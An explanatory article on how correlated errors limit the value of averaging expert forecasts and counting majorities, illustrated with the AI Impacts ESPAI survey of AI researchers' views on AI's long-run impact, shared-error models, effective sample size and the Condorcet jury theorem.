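# Combining correlated expert estimates of AI's long-run impact

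## What the surveys ask and how the answers are summarised

In the recurring Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks artificial intelligence (AI) researchers how fast the technology will advance and how it will affect the world. For one question about the long run, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. Most people who hear about the answers get only a summary, such as the percentage of optimists or an average risk.

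Summaries like these are a way of combining expert estimates. A combined estimate can be more accurate than most of the individual ones, because one person's mistake offsets another's. This works only to the extent that the mistakes differ. AI researchers read many of the same papers and share many assumptions, and where these lead them to the same mistake, surveying more researchers does not correct it.

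### The question and the 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the journal paper on the 2023 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Respondents' percentages are conditional on HLMI, so a researcher who doubts that anyone will ever build such machines still answers how things would go if someone did.

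The outcomes are loosely defined. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the full wording, which has an example for each extreme ("rapid growth in human flourishing" and "human extinction") but none for the three options in between. Two researchers who expect the same future could therefore choose different options, such as "on balance bad" and "more or less neutral". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, before ESPAI, that offered nearly the same five options and described the worst as "existential catastrophe".

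For the 2023 round, Grace's team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before in any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

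A sample like this could easily over-represent people who already care about AI risk, so the team tried to prevent that. They offered one pilot group $50, or the same sum to charity, and another pilot group nothing. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025). She says the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the questions first mentioned human extinction on their third page. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

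Most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of the respondents, so many results rest on far fewer than 2,778 answers. The question on long-run impact went to everybody, and 2,704 answered. Each respondent also received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version (1,321 answers) asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this. Another (661) asked about human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third (655) added a limit of 100 years. None of the three versions is conditional on HLMI, so these percentages are not strictly comparable with those on the five-outcome scale. Random assignment lets the team check how much answers depend on wording, which matters a good deal on some topics.

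AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the *FAQ*, Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still uses ESPAI figures from the 2023 round.

### Four summaries of the same answers

Suppose five researchers fill in the five-outcome question. The numbers below are invented, in per cent.

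| Respondent | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 35 | 30 | 17 | 3 | +30 |
| B | 10 | 35 | 25 | 30 | 0 | +15 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 5 | +5 |
| D | 25 | 20 | 15 | 28 | 12 | +5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 70 | −95 |
| Median | 15 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 5 | +5 |
| Mean | 14 | 22 | 20 | 26 | 18 | −8 |

A sign count adds the probabilities each respondent gives to the two good outcomes, subtracts those for the two bad ones, and records only whether the result is positive or negative. The result is positive for four of the five respondents, so 80% of this group are what Grace and colleagues call "net optimists".

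A share above a threshold is the proportion of respondents who give an outcome at least some chosen probability. D and E put 10% or more on "extremely bad", so the share at that threshold is 40%. If the threshold is 5%, C also counts and the share is 60%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. For "extremely bad", the sorted answers are 0, 3, 5, 12 and 70, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, here 90/5, or 18%. AI Impacts illustrates the mean by drawing each respondent as a column of equal width, coloured in proportion to that respondent's five answers. The mean for each outcome is the share of the chart that its colour covers.

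These summaries disagree about whether good or bad outcomes are more likely. Four in five respondents are optimists, yet the group's mean probability is 36% for good outcomes and 44% for bad ones. The median probability is 15% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, but the means are 14% and 18%. The summaries disagree because E is far more certain than anyone else. A sign count gives E's 95-point lean the same weight as D's 5-point lean.

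The summaries also respond differently when one person's answer changes. If E moved the 25% on "on balance bad" to "extremely bad", the mean for "extremely bad" would rise from 18% to 23% and the other three summaries would stay the same. If C moved five points from "on balance bad" to "extremely bad", the median would double to 10% and the share at or above 10% would rise from 40% to 60%, but the mean would rise only to 19%. The five medians in the table add up to 93%, so they do not form a set of probabilities that any one person could hold.

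In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents were net optimists, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median probability for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. People misread the median in particular. AI Impacts warns that it means the researcher in the middle of the range gives disaster a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a different mistake in a run of headlines, which reported that "researchers" collectively think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although some respondents gave zero and others gave much more than 5%.

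Some surveys that don't ask for probabilities also produce sign counts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 87% of the AI researchers surveyed think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% think the risks are greater. The 87% includes researchers who see an even balance, so it is not a count of optimists.

### Private error, shared error and correlation

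Each percentage in the table is a point estimate, a single number without a range of uncertainty. The data therefore don't distinguish an answer of 5% based on years of study from a guess of 5%. This matters because only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Saying how wrong a point estimate is requires something to measure it against. For a one-off event like the arrival of HLMI, one workable standard is the probability that a person would give who had all of today's evidence and handled it without mistakes. Call that θ. Expert i's answer is then

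xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the expert's private error, the part unrelated to other people's mistakes, and b is the shared error, the part that all or many experts have in common. Private errors fall on both sides of zero and tend to cancel in an average. The shared error goes through the average untouched.

Suppose the best-supported probability of an extremely bad outcome is 30%. The mean of the five invented answers, 18%, is then 12 points too low. If that gap is private error, due to which five people happened to reply, a few thousand more answers would pull the mean up towards 30%. If it is shared error, perhaps because the whole field has learned to discount the same danger, the mean would stay near 18%. The five answers would look the same in both cases, and also if the best-supported figure were 2% and the field habitually exaggerated. A shared error shifts all the answers together,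 so it can't be detected from their spread.

It does leave a mark across many questions, as errors that rise and fall together. The error correlation, ρ, measures how closely two experts' errors do this, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If all experts are equally noisy and the two kinds of error are independent of each other,

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²)

where σ_b and σ_e are the standard deviations, or typical sizes, of the shared and private errors. With a typical shared error of 6 percentage points and a typical private error of 12, ρ is 36/180, or 0.2.

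This is easy to confuse with correlation between the answers themselves. Take two forecasters who predict the daily temperature in the same town. Both give high numbers on hot days and low numbers on cold ones, so their answers go together, and this is because both are good at the job. If the true temperature varies from question to question with standard deviation σ_θ, independently of the errors, the correlation between answers is

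(σ_θ² + σ_b²) / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_e²)

and the truth and the shared error enter it in exactly the same way. Let the temperature vary by 3 degrees and each forecaster's private error by 1 degree, with no shared error. The answers correlate at 0.9, the errors at 0, and averaging the two forecasts halves the error variance, from 1 to 0.5. Now put the forecasters in a town where the temperature never changes but both rely on one faulty instrument whose readings drift by 3 degrees. Their answers again correlate at 0.9. So do their errors, and averaging cuts the error variance only from 10 to 9.5.

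Agreement among AI researchers could therefore come from a shared understanding of the evidence or from a shared blind spot. Telling which usually requires questions with known answers, and questions about the long run don't have them yet. The format of a study can also increase agreement. In a Delphi study such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had 272 experts and three rounds, participants normally see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own.

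Disagreement among respondents is also less informative than it looks. Grace and colleagues point out that answers to many questions differed so much that only a limited number can be close to the truth, and add that averages of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. Both points are right, but wide disagreement shows only that private errors, which averaging can reduce, are large. Respondents who disagree widely can still share an error in the same direction, which averaging does not remove.

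### Describing opinion and predicting the future

People use surveys like ESPAI to describe what AI researchers believe and to infer what will happen, two purposes that are easy to confuse.

Correlated errors hardly matter when a survey is meant only to describe what researchers think. If every author at the six venues believed the same false premise, a survey could still record their opinions accurately. With some 2,700 answers, sampling noise is also a minor concern. The greater risk is that people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Grace reports that women took part at about 66% of the base rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the base rate and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. She expects the resulting distortion to be small, in the case of women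 because they made up only about one in ten of the people invited.

Those 2,700 answers count for much less when the purpose is prediction, because a larger sample reduces only the private part of the error. For example, a chart from Grace and colleagues shows a narrower uncertainty band around the average forecast for HLMI's arrival in 2023 than in 2022. They attribute this to the larger sample, which allowed a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view. The respondents' own predictions had not converged, and the narrower band does not mean that the arrival date itself had become more certain.

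Grace and colleagues write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", but call them one important piece of the puzzle. In the *FAQ*, Grace gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The first is descriptive. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey refutes that. The second is that every policy on AI already relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. This second reason is about prediction, and its strength depends on how much error those people share.

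O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, reject prediction outright. They object that ESPAI treats respondents as having privileged access to the relevant knowledge, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain researchers are. Their own survey, from the summer of 2024, received 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations and asked about attitudes, including the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. This result is useful as a description of priorities, and it does not contradict ESPAI, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. But O'Donovan and colleagues also call the 3% a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks, and advise policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future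 ones. That advice depends on researchers' sense of which dangers deserve attention, so a blind spot shared by the whole field would distort it just as it would distort a forecast.

Shared error can also distort a survey's description of what researchers believe, if the wording or format of a question shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. A larger sample then makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

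## Why averaging many correlated estimates adds little precision

Averaging n answers leaves the best-supported value θ and the shared error b unchanged and shrinks only the private errors eᵢ:

x̄ = θ + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

Suppose the n experts are equally good and their private errors are independent. The sum of the private errors then has variance nσ_e². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ_e²/n, so the error of the mean has variance

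σ_b² + σ_e²/n

A single expert's error has variance σ² = σ_b² + σ_e². Since the error correlation ρ is the shared part of σ², σ_b² equals ρσ² and σ_e² equals (1−ρ)σ². The variance of the mean's error is therefore

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first does not change. In the earlier example, where the typical shared error is 6 percentage points and ρ is 0.2, one expert is typically off by 13.4 points. The mean of ten experts is typically off by 7.1 points, the mean of 100 by 6.1, and the mean of 2,778 by 6.0.

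On any one question, b is a fixed number. Its standard deviation, σ_b, describes how large b tends to be across many similar questions, assuming it is positive as often as negative. If a field always errs in the same direction, that constant bias is an additional error, which a larger group doesn't reduce either.

### The effective number of experts

The mean of m independent experts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

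n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

For any positive ρ this rises towards 1/ρ as the group grows and never exceeds it.

| Experts in the group | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| 2,778 | 96.6 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 1.67 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1.67 |

If the correlation between experts' estimates, ρ, is 0.6, averaging any number of them gives no more precision than 1.67 independent experts would. Even at a correlation of 0.05, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI are equivalent to only about 20 independent experts. The first 171 are equivalent to 18, so the other 2,607 add less than two. Sample size matters much more when ρ is tiny. At 0.001, the same 2,778 people are equivalent to about 735 independent experts.

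Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied these limits more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Their model assumes a known joint distribution of the sources' errors, which specifies how large each source's errors tend to be and how strongly each pair's errors are correlated. They focus on jointly normal errors, which are easy to work with and, they think, often a reasonable approximation. The formula for n_eff covers the special case in which all sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that Clemen and Winkler derived it by asking how many independent experts would leave a decision maker as uncertain as the dependent ones do.

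Clemen and Winkler call the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". They also find that the value of each further source can fall quickly, and that even an unlimited number of dependent sources can be worth much less than perfect information. The ceiling doesn't depend on normality, because the derivation above uses only variances. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, arrives at the same multiplier and the same limit of 1/ρ for experts' probabilities converted to log odds. The assumption that ρ is known is harder to satisfy, because a single survey can't supply its value.

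### What the standard error measures

Survey reports usually express precision as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by √n. A shared error doesn't affect the spread of the answers, so their standard deviation reflects only private error. The standard error therefore estimates σ_e/√n and omits σ_b, the standard deviation of the shared error.

Suppose 2,778 people give a mean probability of 9% for some outcome, and their answers have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error is 0.23 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 8.6% to 9.4%. If the answers also share an error that is typically 6 points, a 95% interval for the best-supported probability would have to run from zero to about 21%.

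The narrow interval correctly describes uncertainty about the field's average opinion. It shows how far the sample mean is likely to be from θ + b, the mean that the whole field would give, provided that the people who reply resemble those who don't. Four times as many respondents would halve the interval. If all of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts tried to contact had answered, sampling error would be zero, but the mean would still typically be 6 points off as a forecast. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the answers, has the same limitation because every resampled answer contains the same b.

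### Unequal experts and clusters

Real experts differ in skill, and some pairs have more in common than others. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the formula still holds if σ² is the average of the experts' error variances and ρ is the average covariance between two experts' errors divided by that average variance. The formula then gives the exact mean squared error for the mean of the whole group. For smaller groups of k experts, it gives the mean squared error averaged over every possible group of that size. This is because each expert appears equally often across all groups of k, as does each pair, so only the averages matter.

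In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls about 40 economists every quarter, most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few forecasters. Using the survey's forecasts from 1968 to 2023, Diebold and colleagues found that for economic growth one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasters reduces the mean squared error by 16% compared with a single forecaster, and averaging fifteen reduces it by just under 19%. For inflation, where forecasters' errors have less in common, the reductions are 34% and 39%. Whatever the correlation, adding an eleventh forecaster brings only 1.8% of the improvement from adding a second. Statistical tests reject the hypothesis that all pairs of these economists have equally correlated errors, yet the formula fits almost perfectly, as the theorem implies it must.

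When experts differ in accuracy, though, the effective number compares the group with its average member. If two experts have independent errors with variances of 100 and 400, the mean of their estimates has an error variance of 125. That is half the average variance of 250, so the pair counts as two experts, but the better expert's estimate alone would be more precise, with a variance of 100. Someone who knew the variances and correlations could weight the estimates accordingly.

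Clusters change the result more. Suppose respondents belong to G equally large schools of thought with m members each, and errors have a correlation of ρ_w within a school and none between schools. The effective number becomes

n_eff = Gm / (1 + (m−1)ρ_w)

which approaches G/ρ_w as the schools grow. Six schools of 463 people make 2,778. If ρ_w is 0.6, they are worth 10 independent experts, compared with 1.67 if everyone belonged to one school. More members for the existing schools would add almost nothing, but a seventh school of the same size would add another 1.67. A weak link between the schools costs a good deal of this. If errors in different schools have a correlation of just 0.05, the six are worth about 7.

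An average of experts from different schools of thought is less precise when the schools are uneven in size. Suppose 100 experts split evenly between two unrelated schools, with a correlation of 0.6 between errors within each school. Their average is as precise as that of 3.3 independent experts. If 90 belong to one school and 10 to the other, the figure falls to 2.0, because the larger school's shared error dominates the mean. Averaging within each school first and then averaging the two results raises it to 3.2, but this requires knowing who belongs to which school.

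The number of respondents is a poor guide to how much independent judgement a survey contains. Broomell and Budescu describe a related result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who found that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate remaining candidate. Several estimates from the same person are especially highly correlated. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that averaging in more experts generally improves accuracy much more than having one expert use more methods.

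Using a single correlation ρ for all AI researchers may understate the precision gained by averaging if the field contains camps that make different mistakes, and may overstate it for a particular survey if most of the replies come from one camp.

### When a few errors are enormous

With enough respondents, private errors average out, as assumed so far, unless a few are so large that they dominate any average. Distributions that produce such errors are called heavy-tailed or fat-tailed. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that experts' point forecasts often have such errors. Roger Cooke developed structured expert judgement, in which experts state their uncertainty about quantities in their field, including "calibration" quantities whose true values the organisers know or will learn.

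Cooke's simulation illustrating the problem also appears, in more detail, in a conference paper, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*. He draws 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and plots the running average, which soon settles. He then replaces each number with its inverse, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000. The running average jumps whenever a number close to zero comes up, and repeated runs don't settle into a common pattern. This happens because the distribution of the inverses has no finite mean. The chance of an inverse greater than x is 1/x, so 1,000 draws will typically include about one above 1,000, which by itself adds at least 1 to the average. A million draws will typically include about one above a million, which does the same.

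Cooke's real data in the conference paper come from 40 panels, in which 698 experts made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities. He measures the error of a forecast f as a fraction of the true value r, |f − r|/r. The running average of these errors kept rising as he added forecasts. Averaging the medians within each panel hardly helped, beating a randomly chosen expert by a mean difference of only 0.009 on this scale. Larger panels also had slightly larger errors. Cooke concludes in the 2026 paper that adding experts, or making a panel more diverse, makes averaged point forecasts worse.

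The evidence for heavy tails is stronger than the evidence that larger panels are less accurate. Errors measured as a fraction of the true value become very large when that value is close to zero, and for one tiny quantity the averaged forecast was off by eight orders of magnitude. This inflates the mean error, which was more than 23,000 times the true value. But when Cooke left out all quantities below 0.1, the running average of the remaining errors still kept growing. The comparison between panels is weaker evidence because different panels forecast different things and the relationship between size and error was weak. If experts are interchangeable and their errors have a finite mean, adding one can't increase the expected absolute error of the average. For larger panels to do worse, the tails must be extreme or the panels must differ in something besides size.

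*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* finds milder tails in a larger collection of 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates. Most of the fitted distributions have tails between those of the normal and the double-exponential, or slightly heavier than the double-exponential. Averages of such errors converge, but the mean is no longer the most efficient summary. With double-exponential errors, the median of a large group is about as precise as the mean of a group twice the size. The paper recommends averaging the mean and the median as a compromise.

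How much a few extreme answers can move the mean of an AI survey depends on the question. A probability can't exceed 100%, so one respondent among 2,704 can move the mean by at most 0.04 percentage points, and the mean will settle as more people answer. The number of years until high-level machine intelligence has no upper limit, so a few answers in the thousands could dominate the average. A few high answers can also distort the mean in relative terms when the probability is very small. If the best-supported risk were 0.01%, a handful of respondents who said 50% could make the mean many times too high.

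### Combining whole distributions

Cooke's remedy is to ask experts for uncertainty ranges and combine the resulting distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. To get a single forecast, one can either average the experts' medians, or average the probabilities they assign to each possible value and take the median of the combined distribution.

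One question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct answer was 200. The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was quite close to 200. A single enormous estimate can greatly raise an average of medians, but each expert contributes only 1/48 of the probability in the combined distribution, regardless of the size of their estimate.

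Across the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times the error from the one in which Cooke and colleagues gave more weight to experts who had done well on the calibration questions. They describe these results as improvements of 46% and 65%, but the reductions in error are about 32% and 39%. The comparison also changes two things at once, since it brings in the experts' uncertainty and replaces a mean, which is sensitive to outliers, with a median. Just taking the median of the experts' medians might achieve some of the gain.

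Averaging experts' probability distributions has another advantage when their errors are correlated. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a range of roughly 0 to 11. The combined distribution also doesn't automatically narrow as more experts join, so it avoids the false precision of a standard error that shrinks with √n. But it doesn't correct the shared error, so if every expert's range is too low, the combined range will be too.

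In ESPAI's question about long-run impact, each respondent gives a probability distribution by assigning percentages to five outcomes. Taking the mean percentage for each outcome gives every respondent's distribution equal weight. Cooke's argument against averaging point forecasts therefore applies more strongly to predicted dates than to these means.

### Why crowds are often accurate anyway

An obvious objection is that averages have a good record. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that visitors to a country fair had, taken together, guessed the weight of a slaughtered ox almost exactly. Correlated errors are compatible with this, because averaging still removes private error. For any set of answers and any true value,

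(x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the mean estimate equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Unless all the experts give the same estimate, the mean therefore has a smaller squared error than the experts do on average, however strongly their errors are correlated.

The five invented answers for an "extremely bad" outcome in the earlier table were 0, 3, 5, 12 and 70, with a mean of 18. If the best-supported figure is 30, the average squared error of the individual answers is 835.6 and their variance is 691.6. The difference is 144, which is the square of the mean's 12-point error, and the mean is closer to 30 than any of the five answers. If the best-supported figure is 2, the mean is off by 16 points and four of the five people are closer. The mean's squared error is still only 256, while a respondent chosen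 at random would have an average squared error of 947.6, because the fifth person's answer of 70 is so far off.

Averaging helps most when the answers fall on both sides of the truth. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a review (*Forecasting*, 2020), calls this bracketing, and notes that the average can do no worse than the average expert and can do much better when there is some bracketing. If everyone errs on the same side, the absolute error of the mean equals the average of the individual absolute errors, so averaging gains nothing on that measure. A large shared error makes this more likely. Galton's crowd had some protection because many of the guessers, as Cooke points out, were butchers and farmers, whose work would have regularly shown them how much animals weigh.

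Economic forecasters also get regular feedback, and their averages do fairly well. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) finds that in the Survey of Professional Forecasters the mean beats most participants in 67% of forecasts. The average relative error is around 20% for both the mean and the median, compared with 31% for a standard statistical model and 15% for whichever participant turned out to be most accurate. Nobody can reliably identify that participant beforehand, so the average is a sensible choice even though its errors are large.

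The same reasoning supports using the mean of an AI survey over one researcher's opinion when nothing is known about who is more accurate. With ρ at 0.6 and 2,778 respondents, the mean's typical error would be about 23% smaller than a random respondent's. That error would still be about 65 times the survey's standard error.

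## Why counting optimists and pessimists can mislead

Counting optimists and pessimists ignores how good or bad each expert expects AI's impact to be. Yet people use such counts to argue that advanced AI will probably turn out well because most experts expect it to.

This inference has three premises. Each expert has to be more likely than not to pick the right side. The experts' errors have to be independent enough for a majority to be more reliable than one expert. And if the conclusion is that AI is a good prospect overall, the side an expert picks has to match the sign of the expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

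### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for trusting majorities in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person votes correctly with the same probability p, which is above 1/2, and whether one person is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters. It approaches 1 because the share of correct votes settles near p, which is more than half. If p is 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time.

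Treating respondents as independent would make even a narrow majority almost conclusive in a survey of thousands. If each respondent has the same probability p of being right, and both answers start out equally likely, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1−p) raised to the power of its lead in votes. With p at 0.55, a lead of 100 votes gives odds of about 500 million to one, whether the vote was 100 to 0 or 1,100 to 1,000. A 52% majority doesn't justify that much confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), one might see theorems that imply huge groups are infallible as arguments against their own premises.

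The independence assumption is the more obvious weakness. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, so their votes are not statistically independent even when secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that something misled them all.

### When everyone has the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, revise Condorcet's theorem for a model in which the truth affects the votes only through a body of evidence that every juror sees. They give the example of a defendant known to be guilty whom the first ten jurors vote to acquit. This suggests that the evidence is highly misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, as Condorcet assumed, the first ten would not help predict the eleventh.

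Dietrich and List assume that each possible body of evidence has an "ideal" vote, the one the best possible interpreter would cast without knowing the truth. They also assume that each juror matches this vote with a probability above 1/2, and that the jurors vote independently given the evidence. As the jury grows, its majority becomes practically certain to match the ideal vote. The probability that the majority is *right* therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

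Suppose the evidence points the right way 80% of the time and each juror interprets it ideally with probability 0.6. A single juror is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. A majority of 101 jurors is right 79% of the time, and no larger jury can exceed 80%.

Unanimity does not remove this limit either. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, a unanimous guilty verdict from a very large jury raises the probability of guilt to 80%. If the initial probability of guilt is 10%, the verdict raises it only to 31%. A court that required a 95% probability could never convict on such evidence, and Dietrich and List note that even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough. In a very large jury with a known p, a unanimous verdict adds nothing to an ordinary majority of about p, because we learn only whether the evidence favors guilt or innocence in both cases.

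AI researchers resemble these jurors to the extent that they rely on the same papers, test results and arguments. If that material is misleading about the long run, asking more researchers makes it more likely that the majority will be misled. This can happen even when their shared error, as defined earlier, is zero, because θ is the answer that today's evidence best supports, and that answer may be wrong. A shared misreading of the evidence would be an additional source of error.

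Some kinds of dependence are less damaging. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a case in which each voter would be right with probability p alone, but adopts an opinion leader's view with probability q. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by judging independently and correctly, which has probability (1−q)p. The majority of a large group can still overrule the leader if this probability is above 1/2, which requires q to be below 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 0.6, the threshold is one in six. If voters follow the leader more often than that, a very large group is right only as often as the leader is.

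### Whether experts do better than chance

It is hard to defend both the premise that each expert beats chance and the premise that experts' errors are independent, a conflict Dietrich and Spiekermann call a fundamental tension. The errors are plausibly independent only once everything that affects all the experts, including the evidence, is held fixed. But for some bodies of evidence, most experts will be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Each juror is very unlikely to be right in that trial, even if jurors are right in most trials.

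A majority vote can be less accurate than a single expert, even when each expert beats chance on average. Suppose 45% of questions are easy and the rest are deceptive, and each expert is right with probability 0.95 on easy questions and 0.4 on deceptive ones. One expert is right about 65% of the time (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.4). The majority of a huge panel is right on every easy question and wrong on every deceptive one, so it is right only 45% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

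Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid this outcome with a condition they call "tendency to competence". The probability of being right must exceed 1/2 by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin, so it must be 0.7 at least as often as 0.3. Larger groups are then more reliable than smaller ones, although their reliability levels off below certainty if deceptive questions ever occur. This is a reasonable defence of majorities across many questions, but it can't establish whether a particular question is deceptive.

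Feedback is one reason to expect experts to beat chance, since people who learned they were usually wrong could reverse their judgements. Weather forecasters would learn this within weeks. Researchers predicting the long-run effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet have no comparable feedback, so they could keep making the same error without noticing.

How a question divides the possibilities also matters. The philosopher David Estlund objected to jury theorems, arguing that people tend to reject a very specific option even when it is true. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with the claim that you ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning. They think the objection has force only when one option is much more specific than the other. It therefore matters less for "good or bad" than for a count of researchers who think AI will cause human extinction. Extinction is one outcome among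 many, and most researchers could reasonably consider it unlikely even if it were going to happen.

### What a 90% majority is worth

We can use the shared-error model from the previous section to calculate how much a majority proves. Suppose experts estimate the net benefit of a technology on a scale where positive numbers are good. Before anyone consults the experts, the true value θ (again meaning the estimate that today's evidence best supports) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so good and bad are equally likely. Private errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. In a very large panel, 90% of the estimates are positive.

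Let m = θ + b be the centre of the experts' opinions. After private error is added, an expert's estimate is positive with probability Φ(m/0.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Since Φ(1.28) is 0.90, m must be 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

With no shared error, m is the true value itself, and its sign is practically certain.

If there is a shared error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_b, then m is a single noisy measurement of θ, however many experts took part. The usual rule for combining a normal prior with a normal measurement gives θ a mean of m/(1 + σ_b²) and a variance of σ_b²/(1 + σ_b²). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

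P(θ > 0) = Φ( m / (σ_b √(1 + σ_b²)) )

When σ_b = 1, the mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the probability that the true value is positive is Φ(0.45), or about 67%. When σ_b = 2, the mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.89, so the probability falls to Φ(0.14), or about 56%.

The same calculation for other majorities gives these probabilities that the true value is positive:

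| Typical shared error (σ_b) | Error correlation (ρ) | 70% majority | 90% majority | 99% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 68% | 87% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 57% | 67% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 52% | 56% | 60% |

A 90% majority is still excellent evidence if the experts' shared error is typically a quarter as large as the true value tends to be. The 67% figure is based on a shared error that is typically as large as the true value, and the 56% figure on one that is twice as large. Whether errors of that size are plausible depends on the field. Shared error weakens narrow majorities much more, and a 70% majority loses most of its value as evidence at a correlation of 0.5.

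A majority can also grow without any new reason to believe it. Suppose the experts become more alike, so that their typical private error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 while their average estimate stays at 0.64. The share of positive estimates rises from 90% to about 99.5%, but with a typical shared error of 1, the probability that the true value is positive remains 67%. Someone who saw only the count would think the case had become much stronger, even though the average estimate hadn't moved.

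### How large majorities perform in practice

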